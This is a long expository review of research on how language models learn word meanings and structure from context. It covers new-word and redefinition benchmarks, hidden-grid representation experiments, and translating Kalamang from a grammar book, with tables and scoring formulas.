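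Three of their five tasks measure understanding. In the first, a model defines a word, either from the word alone or with one sentence that uses it. In another, it fills a gap in a sentence from four options, which include a near-synonym that doesn't fit. The remaining task is to say how a word was formed, for instance by joining two whole words or by abbreviating a phrase, with or without its definition. The other two tasks are about coining words. For the 13 commercial models, the average percentages of correct answers were:

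| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word from its form alone | 34.7 | 11.1 |
| Define it with one sentence that uses it | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Choose the word that fits a gap | 91.1 | 83.3 |
| Say how the word was formed, from its form alone | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| Say how it was formed, given its definition | 57.2 | 59.3 |

The models could define 11.1 percent of the newest words with no help, probably by working out the meanings rather than recalling them from training data. They defined 19.5 percent of the new words with a transparent form but only 1.9 percent of the most opaque ones. A word like the Korean for "heat-wave pauper", first recorded in 2026, reveals much of its meaning. A word's form can also mislead. One error that Kim and colleagues describe involves the Korean version of "TACO trade", in which the acronym looks like the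 word for the food. The term refers to a bet that Donald Trump will back down from his tariff threats ("Trump always chickens out").

One example sentence raised the share of exact definitions by 17 points for older words and 20 points for newer ones, although the two conditions did not use exactly the same words. A better measure uses only words the model had failed to define on its own. With a sentence, it exactly defined 39.8 percent of such words from before its cutoff and 25.8 percent of those from after it. The rate may be higher for older words because the sentence sometimes reminded the model of something it had half learned in training. That is much less likely for words from after the cutoff, so about a quarter is the better estimate of how often a model learned a new meaning from one use.

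The models may have failed on the remaining three quarters because a single sentence gave them too little information, not because they learn badly. Kim and colleagues tested this by letting three models search the web for words that appeared after their training cutoffs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, defined 23 percent of its 53 words unaided, 42 percent with an example sentence and 70 percent with a search. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 defined 11, 42 and 65 percent of its 55 words under the same conditions. Better information evidently helped a lot, but a search may find a page that already defines the word. The model can then copy that definition instead of working out the meaning itself, as it must from an example sentence.

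The high scores for filling gaps are weaker evidence of learning. Models chose correctly for 85.9 percent of the words they could not define, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. They can often eliminate wrong options without knowing exactly what the right one means, and 48 percent of their wrong choices were the near-synonym.

It is unclear whether newer models learn more from an example sentence. On words from after each model's training cutoff, adding a sentence raised scores by about 5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 24 for GPT-4o, 22 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31 for Claude Sonnet 5. The test had so few of these words for the last two models that each of their scores has a margin of error of about 13 points. The models that can reason before answering ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and might do better with more. Another language model graded the definitions. It agreed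 with a human grader on 91 percent of those written from the word alone and 72 percent of those written from a sentence.

### Does a familiar word resist its definition?

The last two rows of the table show that a definition improved the analysis of older words by 3.3 points and that of newer words by 10.8. Surprisingly, the models ended up slightly better on the newer words, which they had probably never seen, at 59.3 percent against 57.2. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model tends to keep its existing analysis of a familiar word even when given the correct definition. Among the older words, the definition added 5.3 points for those a model could not define unaided and only 0.2 for those it could, which supports this conclusion.

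The second comparison has a simpler explanation. A model that can already define a word learns nothing new from the definition, so there is no reason to expect an improvement. For words from before the cutoff, adding the definition still turned 12 percent of the answers from wrong to right and 8.6 percent from right to wrong, leaving a small overall gain. Some of these changes may be chance variation between runs.

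The reversal also depends heavily on one model, Solar Pro 4, which scored 56.9 percent on older words and 73.1 percent on 52 newer ones. Without it, the average difference would fall from 2.1 points to about one. Some of the persistent errors are also debatable, because they cluster around distinctions on which human annotators disagree too, such as abbreviation versus blending. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these unclear categories explain part of the apparent resistance.

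This task involves no conflict about meaning, because the definition is correct and, for a familiar word, agrees with what the model learned in training. The model has to work out how the word was built, which the definition does not state directly. The result is consistent with models keeping their old analyses of how words are built, but it cannot show whether they would give up an old meaning if a document replaced it.

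### Invented names for objects

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, came closer to a real conflict by giving new names to things in pictures. They made up names for 30 familiar objects (a chair became a "blomwich"), 30 hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 objects designed to resemble nothing in the real world. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, saw the object with its new name among four other captioned pictures. It then had to complete the caption for an altered version of the object.

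All five models used the invented names least for familiar objects, more for the hybrids, and most for wholly new objects. GPT-4o Mini had an especially strong preference for ordinary names. Children similarly tend to assume that a thing has only one name, so they attach an unfamiliar word to an unfamiliar object. But a model that writes "chair" may still have learned "blomwich". The picture shows a chair, and the caption called for the word that described it best, so a person who knew both names might well choose the ordinary one.

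In a separate test, models rated from 1 to 7 whether the original and the altered object could share the new name, and 30 people gave 2,400 ratings on the same scale. Both people and models lowered their ratings more for missing parts and distorted shapes than for changes of colour, but the models gave much higher ratings. By the tenth step in a series of up to twenty alterations, people's average ratings for missing parts and distorted shapes had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6.

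Tür and colleagues then showed one model, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects. It gave 30 percent of the pairs a 6, which means "agree", usually when the second object was one of the wholly new ones. It may therefore apply new names to new objects partly because it applies them to anything unfamiliar. If so, it has learned the word without learning which objects the concept excludes. The models tested were fairly small and not the latest, which limits how far the result applies to current ones.

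### Filling an empty slot and overwriting an occupied one

A model has no stored meaning for a new word, so it can get the meaning only from the document and any hints in the word's form. If the document instead redefines a familiar word, the new definition has to override the old meaning, which stays in the weights and can affect the answer whenever the word comes up.

Suppose a contract states that "loan" means what the dictionary calls a brall. The correct answers are the same under either name because the concept is the same. If Ana moves house before Ben has repaid anything, he owes her nothing. A model that loses track of the clause about "loan" can fall back on the word's ordinary meaning and answer confidently that Ben owes 200 euros. If it loses track of the definition of "brall", it has no ordinary meaning to use and may detect that the definition is missing. Asking the same questions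 under both names would isolate the effect of using a word that already has a meaning.

In 2022, WinoDict compared invented words with existing words given new definitions, and found that the main difficulty was working from a definition at all, rather than interference from a word's old meaning. On the Winograd puzzles, PaLM scored 20 points lower with redefined words than with ordinary ones. It scored 17 points lower with invented words, so the old meaning accounted for only 3 points of the drop. On WinoGrande, the old meaning accounted for 8 points of a 25-point drop. As models get better at using definitions, old meanings could cause a larger share of the remaining errors.

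The results for plausible words in MAGNIFICo show that a word's existing meaning is not always a disadvantage. It helps if it is close to the new meaning and hurts if it is contrary. A close match can also make it hard to tell whether the model has learned the new meaning. If "overpaid" is defined as earning more than 30,000, a model that ignored the definition would still often produce the right names, because many people whom anyone would call overpaid do earn more than that. The errors would appear only where the two meanings differ, such as for an employee on 31,000 whom nobody would normally call overpaid. A test of redefined words should include plenty of such cases.

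When a model keeps to the old meaning, it may have understood the new one and treated it as a mistake. If a glossary defines "fear" as publicly recommending something, a reader could reasonably suspect a misprint. The way a document introduces a change may therefore matter. In the reversed-label tests of *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, instruction-tuned PaLM models were worse at accepting the reversal than ordinary ones, but only the examples revealed it. Patel and colleagues used explicit descriptions and found that instruction-tuned models did better than the versions without that training, often by a wide margin. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results are compatible if instruction tuning makes models more responsive to what a user states outright and less responsive to a pattern that looks like an error. In that case, a model is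 more likely to adopt a special meaning of "loan" if a contract states that the word has one than if the contract merely uses the word in an unusual way.

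## Whether a meaning picked up in context can be put to new uses

The experiments on new words judged models by their answers. Other researchers have looked at the vectors a model computes for a word to find out whether they reflect a new meaning and whether the model can then use that meaning for a different kind of task.

### A hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, short for "in-context learning of representations", gave familiar words a new role by placing them at random on a grid that the model never saw. One possible arrangement is:

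| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | river | chair | cloud |
| Row 2 | stone | piano | ticket | lamp |
| Row 3 | goat | letter | copper | window |
| Row 4 | bread | tiger | spoon | garden |

A program takes a random walk on the grid, moving one step up, down, left or right each time and writing down the word it lands on. A walk might begin "apple river piano letter copper ticket". The model reads the walk and predicts the next word. After "ticket", the valid answers are "chair", "piano", "lamp" and "copper", and the model's score is the total probability it gives them. Park and colleagues call this task graph tracing, because a set of points with connections is a graph.

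The arrangement is random, so the model can't have learned it in training. But the new meaning is very limited, because the model can learn nothing about "ticket" except its position relative to the other words.

Park and colleagues mainly studied the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They averaged its vectors for each word over the latest part of the walk and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. In another version, they arranged the words in a ring. The vectors for "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as they were in the ring.

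Words sometimes kept their old meanings. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the normal week, and the scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth. But with enough context, the model predicted valid neighbours in the scrambled order.

### Measuring the match

A drawing can flatter the result, so researchers also measure how well the vectors match the grid. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words. Dividing by the same sum for all pairs makes different models easier to compare:

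normalised energy = Σ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|² / Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A lower value means neighbours have more similar vectors. Without the division, a model could reach zero by giving every word the same vector, even though those vectors would contain no information about the grid.

Distance correlation compares all the distances, not only those between neighbours:

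distance correlation = correlation between |hᵢ − hⱼ| and the number of steps from i to j

A small example uses only the four words in the top left corner of the table and gives each a vector of two numbers. If the vectors are apple (0, 0), river (1, 0), stone (0, 1) and piano (1, 1), the four neighbouring pairs each have a squared distance of 1 and the two diagonal pairs each have a squared distance of 2. The normalised energy is 4/8, or 0.5. The distance correlation is 1, because the pairs two steps apart in the table also have vectors that are farther apart. If "river" and "piano" swap vectors, the energy rises to 6/8, or 0.75, and the correlation falls to −0.5.

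### Does the model use the map?

Researchers may be able to read the grid off a model's vectors even if the model makes no use of it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert if it plays no causal role in the model's response, deployable if it does play one, and flexibly deployable if it also plays one in contexts other than the one that produced it. To test for a causal role, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the answers change.

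Park and colleagues found that energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and concluded that the reorganised vectors allowed the model to do the task. They also changed the current word's vector to match, in the two main directions, the vector of a word elsewhere on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without the change. They described this experiment as preliminary and the vectors' causal role as partial.

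Arditi offered a simpler explanation in the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Each layer of the model has several attention units, called heads, that run in parallel. Some heads copy information from the previous word into the current one. Others, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve whatever came next. If "ticket lamp" appeared earlier in the walk, the two kinds of head together can predict "lamp" the next time "ticket" appears. Every step in the walk joins two neighbours, so the model can get a valid answer by copying an earlier step, without needing a map.

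Llama's accuracy was normally about 90 percent after a thousand words. When Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell to about 40 percent, but the map remained. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-word heads reduced accuracy to about 30 percent and destroyed the map. Switching off 32 random heads made little difference.

The map could be a by-product of the previous-word heads. They mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid, so neighbours end up with similar vectors. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. This one step produced a recognisable grid. This explanation does not account for why the map appears only late in the walk, although the heads are active from the start.

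Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy did not follow the curve they expected from a model that copies. For a grid with n words and a context of length l, that curve was 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, the chance that a given word has already appeared. But this assumes that a model copies perfectly after seeing a word once. A model that copies less reliably would follow a different curve, so the mismatch is weak evidence against copying.

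Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), tested the map more directly by removing from Llama's vectors the three directions that contained most of it. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing three random directions had no effect. With the 32 strongest copying heads already off, removing the map still reduced accuracy from 28 to 20 percent, which is close to chance. The map therefore seems to contribute to the predictions, although most of the accuracy comes from copying.

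Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, also concluded that the two mechanisms operate together. They mixed stretches from a grid and a ring in one context and found both shapes in Llama's vectors, in separate directions. They then added the difference between the average vectors for grid and ring contexts to the vectors in a ring context, which moved the predictions about 45 percent of the way towards those for a grid. In another experiment, they transplanted the final word's vector from a grid context into a ring context, and the model favoured grid neighbours even when the two words had never appeared together in the ring context. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the effect was strongest in the last few layers, where the transplanted vector may already have contained the finished prediction.

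All these tests used next-word prediction, the same task that produced the map. A meaning is more useful if it also helps with other tasks.

### Using the grid for something else

Lepori and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models (Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion). They arranged 16 or 25 words in a grid or a line. For the lines, the models saw random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. All four models generally formed the map, but it sometimes faded as the context grew, so the researchers chose the context length with the highest distance correlation.

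The first experiment made only a small change to the original task. In one condition, the walk was the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, so a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer. The models were reliable in the first condition and did poorly in the second. The map was at least as clear in the second condition, and walks of 1,500 words did not help, so the models had evidently formed the map but could not use it a few tokens later.

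The second experiment, adaptive world modelling, added a new task in which the model saw worked examples of a rule after the walk, such as moving two steps down, and had to apply it to another word. In the grid above, the examples might pair "apple" with "goat" and "river" with "letter", and the model would have to pair "chair" with "copper". The two words in such a pair are never neighbours, so the model can't find the answer by copying a step from the walk. With a one-step rule it can, and choosing at random among the neighbours it has seen is right 31 to 33 percent of the time on the grids and 52 to 53 percent on the lines.

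All four models did poorly. Their best grid results were about 40 percent, for both one-step and two-step rules on the 4-by-4 grid. The one-step result is barely better than guessing a neighbour. On the two-step rule, a model could get 33 percent by elimination, compared with 6 percent by choosing at random among all 16 words. The six example pairs in the prompt and the word to be paired use up 13 of the words, which leaves only three to guess from.

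To check whether the rule itself was too hard, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of the words and their coordinates. Some models then scored over 75 percent on the 4-by-4 grid with both rules. Results still varied but were usually much better than with a walk. The main difficulty was therefore working out a usable layout from the walk.

The vectors fit this explanation. The words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the worked examples than in the walk, which Lepori and colleagues took as a sign that the models were not using the map to learn the rule. If Arditi is right about where the map comes from, it should be weaker in the examples, because the word before "goat" in an example is "apple", which is not its neighbour on the grid, and mixing their vectors would blur the map.

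### Models that reason before answering

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5). Given a 1,500-word walk, or 1,500 pairs for the lines, they mostly did better than the open models. Some had moderate success with one-step and two-step rules on the lines, but accuracy collapsed on the grids.

With the coordinates in the prompt, however, both Gemini models scored close to 100 percent. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they usually described a grid of the right size, but the grading did not require them to put the words in the right places. Telling the reasoning models the size of the grid and that the rule concerned positions improved their scores but did not make them perfect. They could clearly apply the rule, and their main difficulty was still reconstructing the layout.

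More reasoning did not reliably help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning. Early mistakes carried forward in the written reasoning could explain some of these cases.

### Practice on other grids

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) that models improve if they first see the whole task solved on other grids. Each demonstration had its own walk, example pairs and correct answer, with the words in different places, so the model could not copy an answer. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar with three demonstrations and seen no improvement, but they had kept every word in the same place and used only three example pairs each time. Matsutani and colleagues gave nine models up to 32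 demonstrations, and all nine improved. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 percent with reasoning turned off.

Much of the improvement came from elimination. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which removed the information about neighbours, three small Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. They had apparently learned from the demonstrations to choose a word that had not yet appeared in a pair. Stronger models, including GPT-6.1-Terra, did clearly worse with a shuffled walk, so they must also have used the order of the words.

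Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations, which did not make the map any clearer, moved it into directions from which the model could use it more easily. To test this, they compared the damage from removing the map from the Qwen3 models' vectors with the damage from removing random directions. In all 15 comparisons, removing the map did more damage, relative to removing random directions, with 16 demonstrations than with none. The difference was statistically significant in 12.

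The individual figures are less convincing. For the smallest model on the 4-by-4 grid, removing the map lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 0.117 without demonstrations and by 0.106 with 16. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.221 without demonstrations and by 0.052 with 16, so the whole shift in the comparison came from the random directions. The demonstrations may therefore have made this model less sensitive to interference in general, rather than more dependent on the map. On some grids, however, the largest of the three models became more sensitive to losing the map.

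### From random walks to reference documents

These results are weak evidence that a model can't do much with a meaning it picks up from a document, because a reference document usually states its content outright, while a random walk never states where anything is. A dictionary defines "brall", for example, so the reader doesn't have to infer the definition from a thousand loans. The closer comparison is the condition with coordinates, where some of the small open models scored over 75 percent and the Gemini models made almost no mistakes. Reconstructing a grid from 1,500 words would also be hard for a person without pen and paper.

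The coordinate condition is still an easy test. The model can find the position of "chair", add two to the row number and look up the word there, "copper", without forming a map of the whole. This meets the transfer condition for learning a concept because the list does not contain the pair "chair" and "copper". But the test uses only 16 or 25 words and one rule, so it provides little evidence about documents in which dozens of definitions depend on one another.

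Documents also leave a lot unstated. A railway manual might list the next stop after each station but include no map, so a reader would have to assemble the network to answer a question about a journey with two changes. Lepori and colleagues' experiments similarly showed models lines only as pairs of neighbours, and even the reasoning models had only partial success with them. A contract may use a term without defining it, so the reader has to infer its meaning from use. Models are also relatively weak on the tasks in Dou and colleagues' CL-bench that require them to find a rule in data.

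Someone who has only raw examples could ask the model to write out the underlying rule or layout, then check that description and supply it with the question. The experiments with coordinates suggest that models can work well from a correct description. They are less dependable at producing one, so checking the description is the most important step.

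## Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

A grammar book states a language's rules explicitly and illustrates them with translated sentences, so it gives a model far more help than a random walk does. Since 2023, researchers have used a grammar book for Kalamang to test whether models can translate a language almost entirely absent from their training data. About 130 people speak Kalamang, most of them on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia.

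### The language and the benchmark

Kalamang differs from English in ways that affect almost every sentence. According to the grammar sketch in *An Incomplete Loop* (2024), the object comes before the verb, words like "in" and "from" follow their noun, nouns normally have no plural form, and there are no articles. One sentence from the book means "The dog has bitten the fish":

| Kalamang | bal | se | sor=at | koraru |
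|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | dog | already | fish + object marker | bite |

Linguists call the second line an interlinear gloss. It gives the meaning or function of each morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word. Here *sor* means "fish", and the ending *-at* marks the fish as the thing bitten.

The benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, uses the linguist Eline Visser's *A Grammar of Kalamang* (2022). A model receives the book, a word list and about 400 parallel sentences (sentences paired with their translations). It then translates 50 short sentences in each direction. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* that more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar. A model that could translate from such materials would therefore be useful for many other languages.

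Kalamang is not entirely new to language models. The test sentences have been online since November 2020 as examples in Visser's dictionary, and some contain Indonesian words such as *untuk* ("for"). But models can translate very little Kalamang without the documents, so if a model does well with the book, the book is almost certainly the reason. Without any materials, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, translated "Ma kaleuna ning" ("He has a kidney-disease") as "You are very kind."

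### Scoring a translation by overlap

Very few people can judge a Kalamang translation, so researchers normally use software to compare it with a reference translation. The most common score in these experiments, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters the two texts share. For each length from one to six characters, the software calculates the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference (precision) and the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output (recall). If P and R are the averages over the six lengths, then

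chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

Identical texts score 100. The formula gives more weight to recall, so a model generally loses more by leaving something out than by adding something.

Suppose the reference is "the dog bit the fish" and a model writes "the fish bit the dog". Without spaces, which the usual software ignores, each text has 16 characters. They share all 16 single characters, 14 of the 15 pairs, 12 of the 14 sequences of three, 10 of the 13 sequences of four, 7 of the 12 sequences of five and 4 of the 11 sequences of six. Precision and recall are equal because the texts have the same length. Both average 75 percent, so the translation scores 75 even though it reverses who bit whom.

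A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. In the example, all five words and three of the four pairs match, so the score rises to 78. Aycock and colleagues prefer chrF++ because it accounts for word order, but the matching single words can outweigh the unmatched pairs.

Overlap scores can also be too low. The Kalamang pronoun *ma* can mean either "he" or "she", but a model that writes "He/She" loses points if the reference has "He". In general, though, the scores are too high. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) used artificial languages with known correct translations and found that chrF++ and similar measures strongly overstated how often models were right. Small differences in score also mean little. Aycock and colleagues cite research suggesting that two systems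 must differ by about 3 chrF points before more than 90 percent of people agree on which is better.

### The comparison with a human learner

Google made the benchmark well known in February 2024, when it announced Gemini 1.5. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis claimed that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a Kalamang grammar, learned to translate English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". The blog post *the one and a half gemini* quotes scores of 58.3 chrF for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57.0 for the human learner, who did not speak Kalamang, and 45.8 for the best earlier model. Without the reference materials, Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations were almost random.

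The model did less well in the other direction, from Kalamang into English. Gemini 1.5 scored 4.36 out of 6 and the human learner scored 5.52, according to figures from Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, reported by Computer Weekly. Petty and colleagues describe the same work as showing that models fall short of the human baseline. That is fair for these ratings but not for the chrF score for translation into Kalamang.

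It is also unclear how reliable the ratings are. *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini 1.5*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator, quotes a sceptic who asked whether any of the roughly 200 people able to judge the translations had been consulted. According to Aycock and colleagues, Google's rater was the human learner, who was not fluent and was also rating their own translations. They add that the learner may have picked up some Kalamang from the test sentences, which would make the human score too high. A single learner's results also can't show how well people in general translate using the book.

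### Examples or explanations

A model could do well on this benchmark without understanding any of Visser's explanations, because the book also contains over a thousand translated examples. Aycock and colleagues therefore divided it into two parts. One contained the example sentences with their glosses and translations, along with pairs of Kalamang and English words. This part made up less than a fifth of the text. The other contained everything else, mainly explanations of the grammar. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole book, one of its parts or other materials, and tested it on all 100 sentences in both directions. The chrF++ scores were:

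| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples as a clean list, with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Examples as a clean list, without glosses | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

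The model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but only 0.7 points higher than with a cleaner list of the same examples with glosses. Aycock and colleagues concluded that almost all the improvement came from the examples.

The shortest material in the table was also the most effective for translating into Kalamang. For each word in the sentence to be translated, software picked the five example sentences with the most similar character sequences. These prompts averaged about 850 tokens, by the researchers' count, and scored 4.5 points higher than the whole book, which has nearly 100,000. It may be harder for a model to find a useful example in a book than in a short selection.

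The explanations alone doubled the scores from the no-document baseline, but they also contain a lot of vocabulary. For example, in a passage about word endings, Visser mentions that *lenget* ("villager") comes from *leng* ("village"). A model can learn both words from this passage without ever applying the rule about endings. The word list, which has no rules, gave a much higher score than the explanations for translation into Kalamang and about the same score for translation into English.

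The sentence "Kalamang esun mu walorkawat reitkon" means that the family of Kalamang's father has a hundred coconut leaf stems. With the explanations, the model translated it as "The Kalamang people have one hundred walorkawat." It got the number and part of the structure right but left the noun untranslated. The model wrote about a man with many coconut leaves when given the examples, and about people fishing for lobsters when given the whole book.

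In another sentence, someone named Camat arrives with family. Given either the whole book or the explanations, the model translated the name as "District Officer", the meaning of *camat* in Indonesian. The prompt contained no translation of the name, so the model relied on knowledge from training.

The comparison does not completely separate grammar from examples, because glosses also contain grammar. The gloss of the sentence about the dog, for example, labels *-at* as an object marker. Adding glosses to the clean list raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7 and barely changed the score for translation into English. Some of that gain may have come from the grammatical labels, but glosses also translate each word separately, so the model may just have had better vocabulary.

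### How much depends on vocabulary

Aycock and colleagues tested whether vocabulary alone could explain the scores. For each of 17 prompts, they calculated coverage, the share of the different words in the correct translations that appeared somewhere in the prompt. They then fitted a straight line that predicted the chrF++ score from coverage. For translation into Kalamang, their published figures give approximately

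score = 14.4 + 0.37 × coverage (in percent)

Each additional 10 percentage points of coverage goes with a score about 3.7 points higher. Coverage accounted for 84 percent of the variation in scores between prompts for translation into Kalamang (R² = 0.84) and 87 percent for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues concluded that the explanations gave no significant benefit beyond the words they contained.

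The explanations covered 35 percent of the Kalamang words, for which the line predicts a score of about 27, but the model scored only 22.6 with them. With the examples, which covered 41 percent, it scored 30.8, slightly above the predicted score of just under 30. This supports the view that the model made poor use of the explanations.

However, the strong overall fit is partly due to three prompts that contained no Kalamang and produced low scores. Without them, coverage accounts for only about 57 percent of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang. The selection and presentation of the material also matter. The clean list without glosses, the whole book and the five similar examples per word all had coverage of about 46 percent, but they scored 26.6, 34.4 and 38.9.

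The explanations might have helped a little when the model had plenty of vocabulary. With the word list, the clean examples without glosses and the additional parallel sentences, it scored 40.7 when translating into Kalamang. When the whole book replaced the clean examples, it scored 43.7, even though coverage was slightly lower. But the book also contains the glosses, which could account for the difference. Translation into English did not improve.

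None of these results came close to a good translation. Gemini's best score was 46.6, for translation into English. It did far better on the same sentences in Dutch, German, French and Spanish.

### A small translation model trained on the examples

If the examples contain nearly all the useful information, a model given only the examples should translate about as well as one given the whole book. Aycock and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights, on the example sentences for an hour on a single graphics processor. NLLB scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It scored 28.6 when translating into English, nearly 6 points below Gemini.

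NLLB's match with Gemini on translation into Kalamang shows that the explanations are not necessary for a score of about 34. Gemini may still have used them, because a model built for translation, like NLLB, can reach the same score in a different way from a general model. When Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on the same sentences, it scored only 20.2 into Kalamang and 19.3 into English.

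### Other languages

Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nepali and Guarani, using 1,012 test sentences for each, to check whether the results applied beyond Kalamang. Gemini already had some ability in both languages. Its scores for translation into Nepali were 42.5 with no material, 42.6 with a whole grammar book, 42.5 with the book's examples and 41.8 with its explanations. Its scores for translation into Guarani, in the same order, were 26.6, 22.2, 25.8 and 19.3.

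The explanations were again less useful than the examples, and for Guarani they made the translations noticeably worse. But the examples did not help in these two comparisons either, so the check is weak evidence about how a model learns a new language. It mainly suggests that a long grammar can hurt translation when the model already knows some of the language.

The results are more mixed in Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Back to School*, who tested GPT-4-turbo on 16 languages with few resources, including Kalamang. They started with dictionary entries, then added a few parallel sentences and finally an entire grammar book. The chrF++ scores for Kalamang were:

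| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Dictionary entries | 27.1 | 18.7 |
| Dictionary entries and sentences | 41.9 | 27.6 |
| Dictionary entries, sentences and grammar | 37.3 | 34.8 |

The grammar book lowered the score for translating into Kalamang by 4.6 points and raised the score for translating into English by 7.2. For Natugu, another language with very little presence online, it raised the score into English from 9.9 to 23.7. Across all 16 languages, prompts with a grammar book scored best for three languages when translating from English and for six when translating into English. For six others, GPT-4-turbo translated into English best without any material.

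These gains do not contradict Aycock and colleagues, because Hus and Anastasopoulos always used the whole book, which may have helped by supplying more examples and vocabulary. They found that grammar books helped most for languages with the fewest parallel sentences, which fits that explanation. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey of research on language models and linguistics, describes the English translations that such prompts produced for languages like Kalamang as "almost usable".

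### Tasks that depend more on grammar

A model can often translate well enough without knowing much grammar, so Aycock and colleagues also tried two tasks that require it more directly. One is grammaticality judgment, in which the model sees a real Kalamang sentence beside an altered version and must choose the real one. The researchers altered sentences by swapping two neighbouring words, swapping two random words or shuffling the entire sentence. Guessing would be right half the time. On English sentences, Gemini chose correctly at least 99 percent of the time.

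Gemini was poor at detecting swapped adjacent words in Kalamang, whatever material it had. Across the three kinds of alteration, it did at least as well with the examples as with the whole book, and up to 5 percentage points better. It did up to 18 points better with the examples than with the explanations, even though the explanations include the word-order rules that the task tests.

In gloss prediction, the model produces the line of meanings and grammatical labels beneath a Kalamang sentence. Gemini labelled 45.4 percent of the morphemes correctly with only the book's examples, 40.1 percent with the whole book and 21.0 percent with only the explanations. A program that relies only on how often each label occurs got 44.0 percent.

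Aycock and colleagues then tried supplying the grammar in a different form. Grambank is a database that records the main grammatical features of thousands of languages as answers to standard questions, such as whether a language has definite articles. The researchers turned its entries for Kalamang and English into a long prompt that stated each answer and explained what the feature meant. The prompt contained no Kalamang words, so it did not improve translation into Kalamang on its own.

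The typological prompt combined with the book's examples gave the best overall results in grammaticality judgment, up to 3 points better than the examples alone. In gloss prediction, it raised the share of correct morphemes from 45.4 to 46.1 percent. Aycock and colleagues concluded that models can use grammatical information if it is in a suitable form and the task calls for it.

The evidence for this is weak. The gloss test had only 97 sentences with 447 words, so an improvement of 0.7 points amounts to a handful of morphemes. The share of fully correct words fell from 42.1 to 40.9 percent. If the judgment task used the same 100 sentences as the translation test, a gain of 3 points means three more correct choices. The gap between the examples and the explanations is much larger, so that finding is more reliable.

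### Why the explanations may have helped so little

Models translated Kalamang better with examples than with stated rules, but the hidden-grid experiments seem to show the opposite pattern. In those, models did much better with a list of coordinates than when they had to infer the layout from a walk. One difference is that the coordinates contained everything needed for the answer, while the rule that the object comes before the verb does not help a model that does not know the words for "dog" and "fish". A fairer test of the grammar explanations would always give the model a complete word list and vary only the rules.

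Visser also wrote her book for linguists, so it describes the language in technical terms rather than teaching it step by step. One passage explains that Kalamang attaches "clitics" to words after other endings, and lists several kinds with cross-references to other chapters. A person without training in linguistics would also struggle to use the book. The result may therefore depend as much on this kind of book as on the models. Manuals and statutes, by contrast, are usually written for the people who have to apply them.

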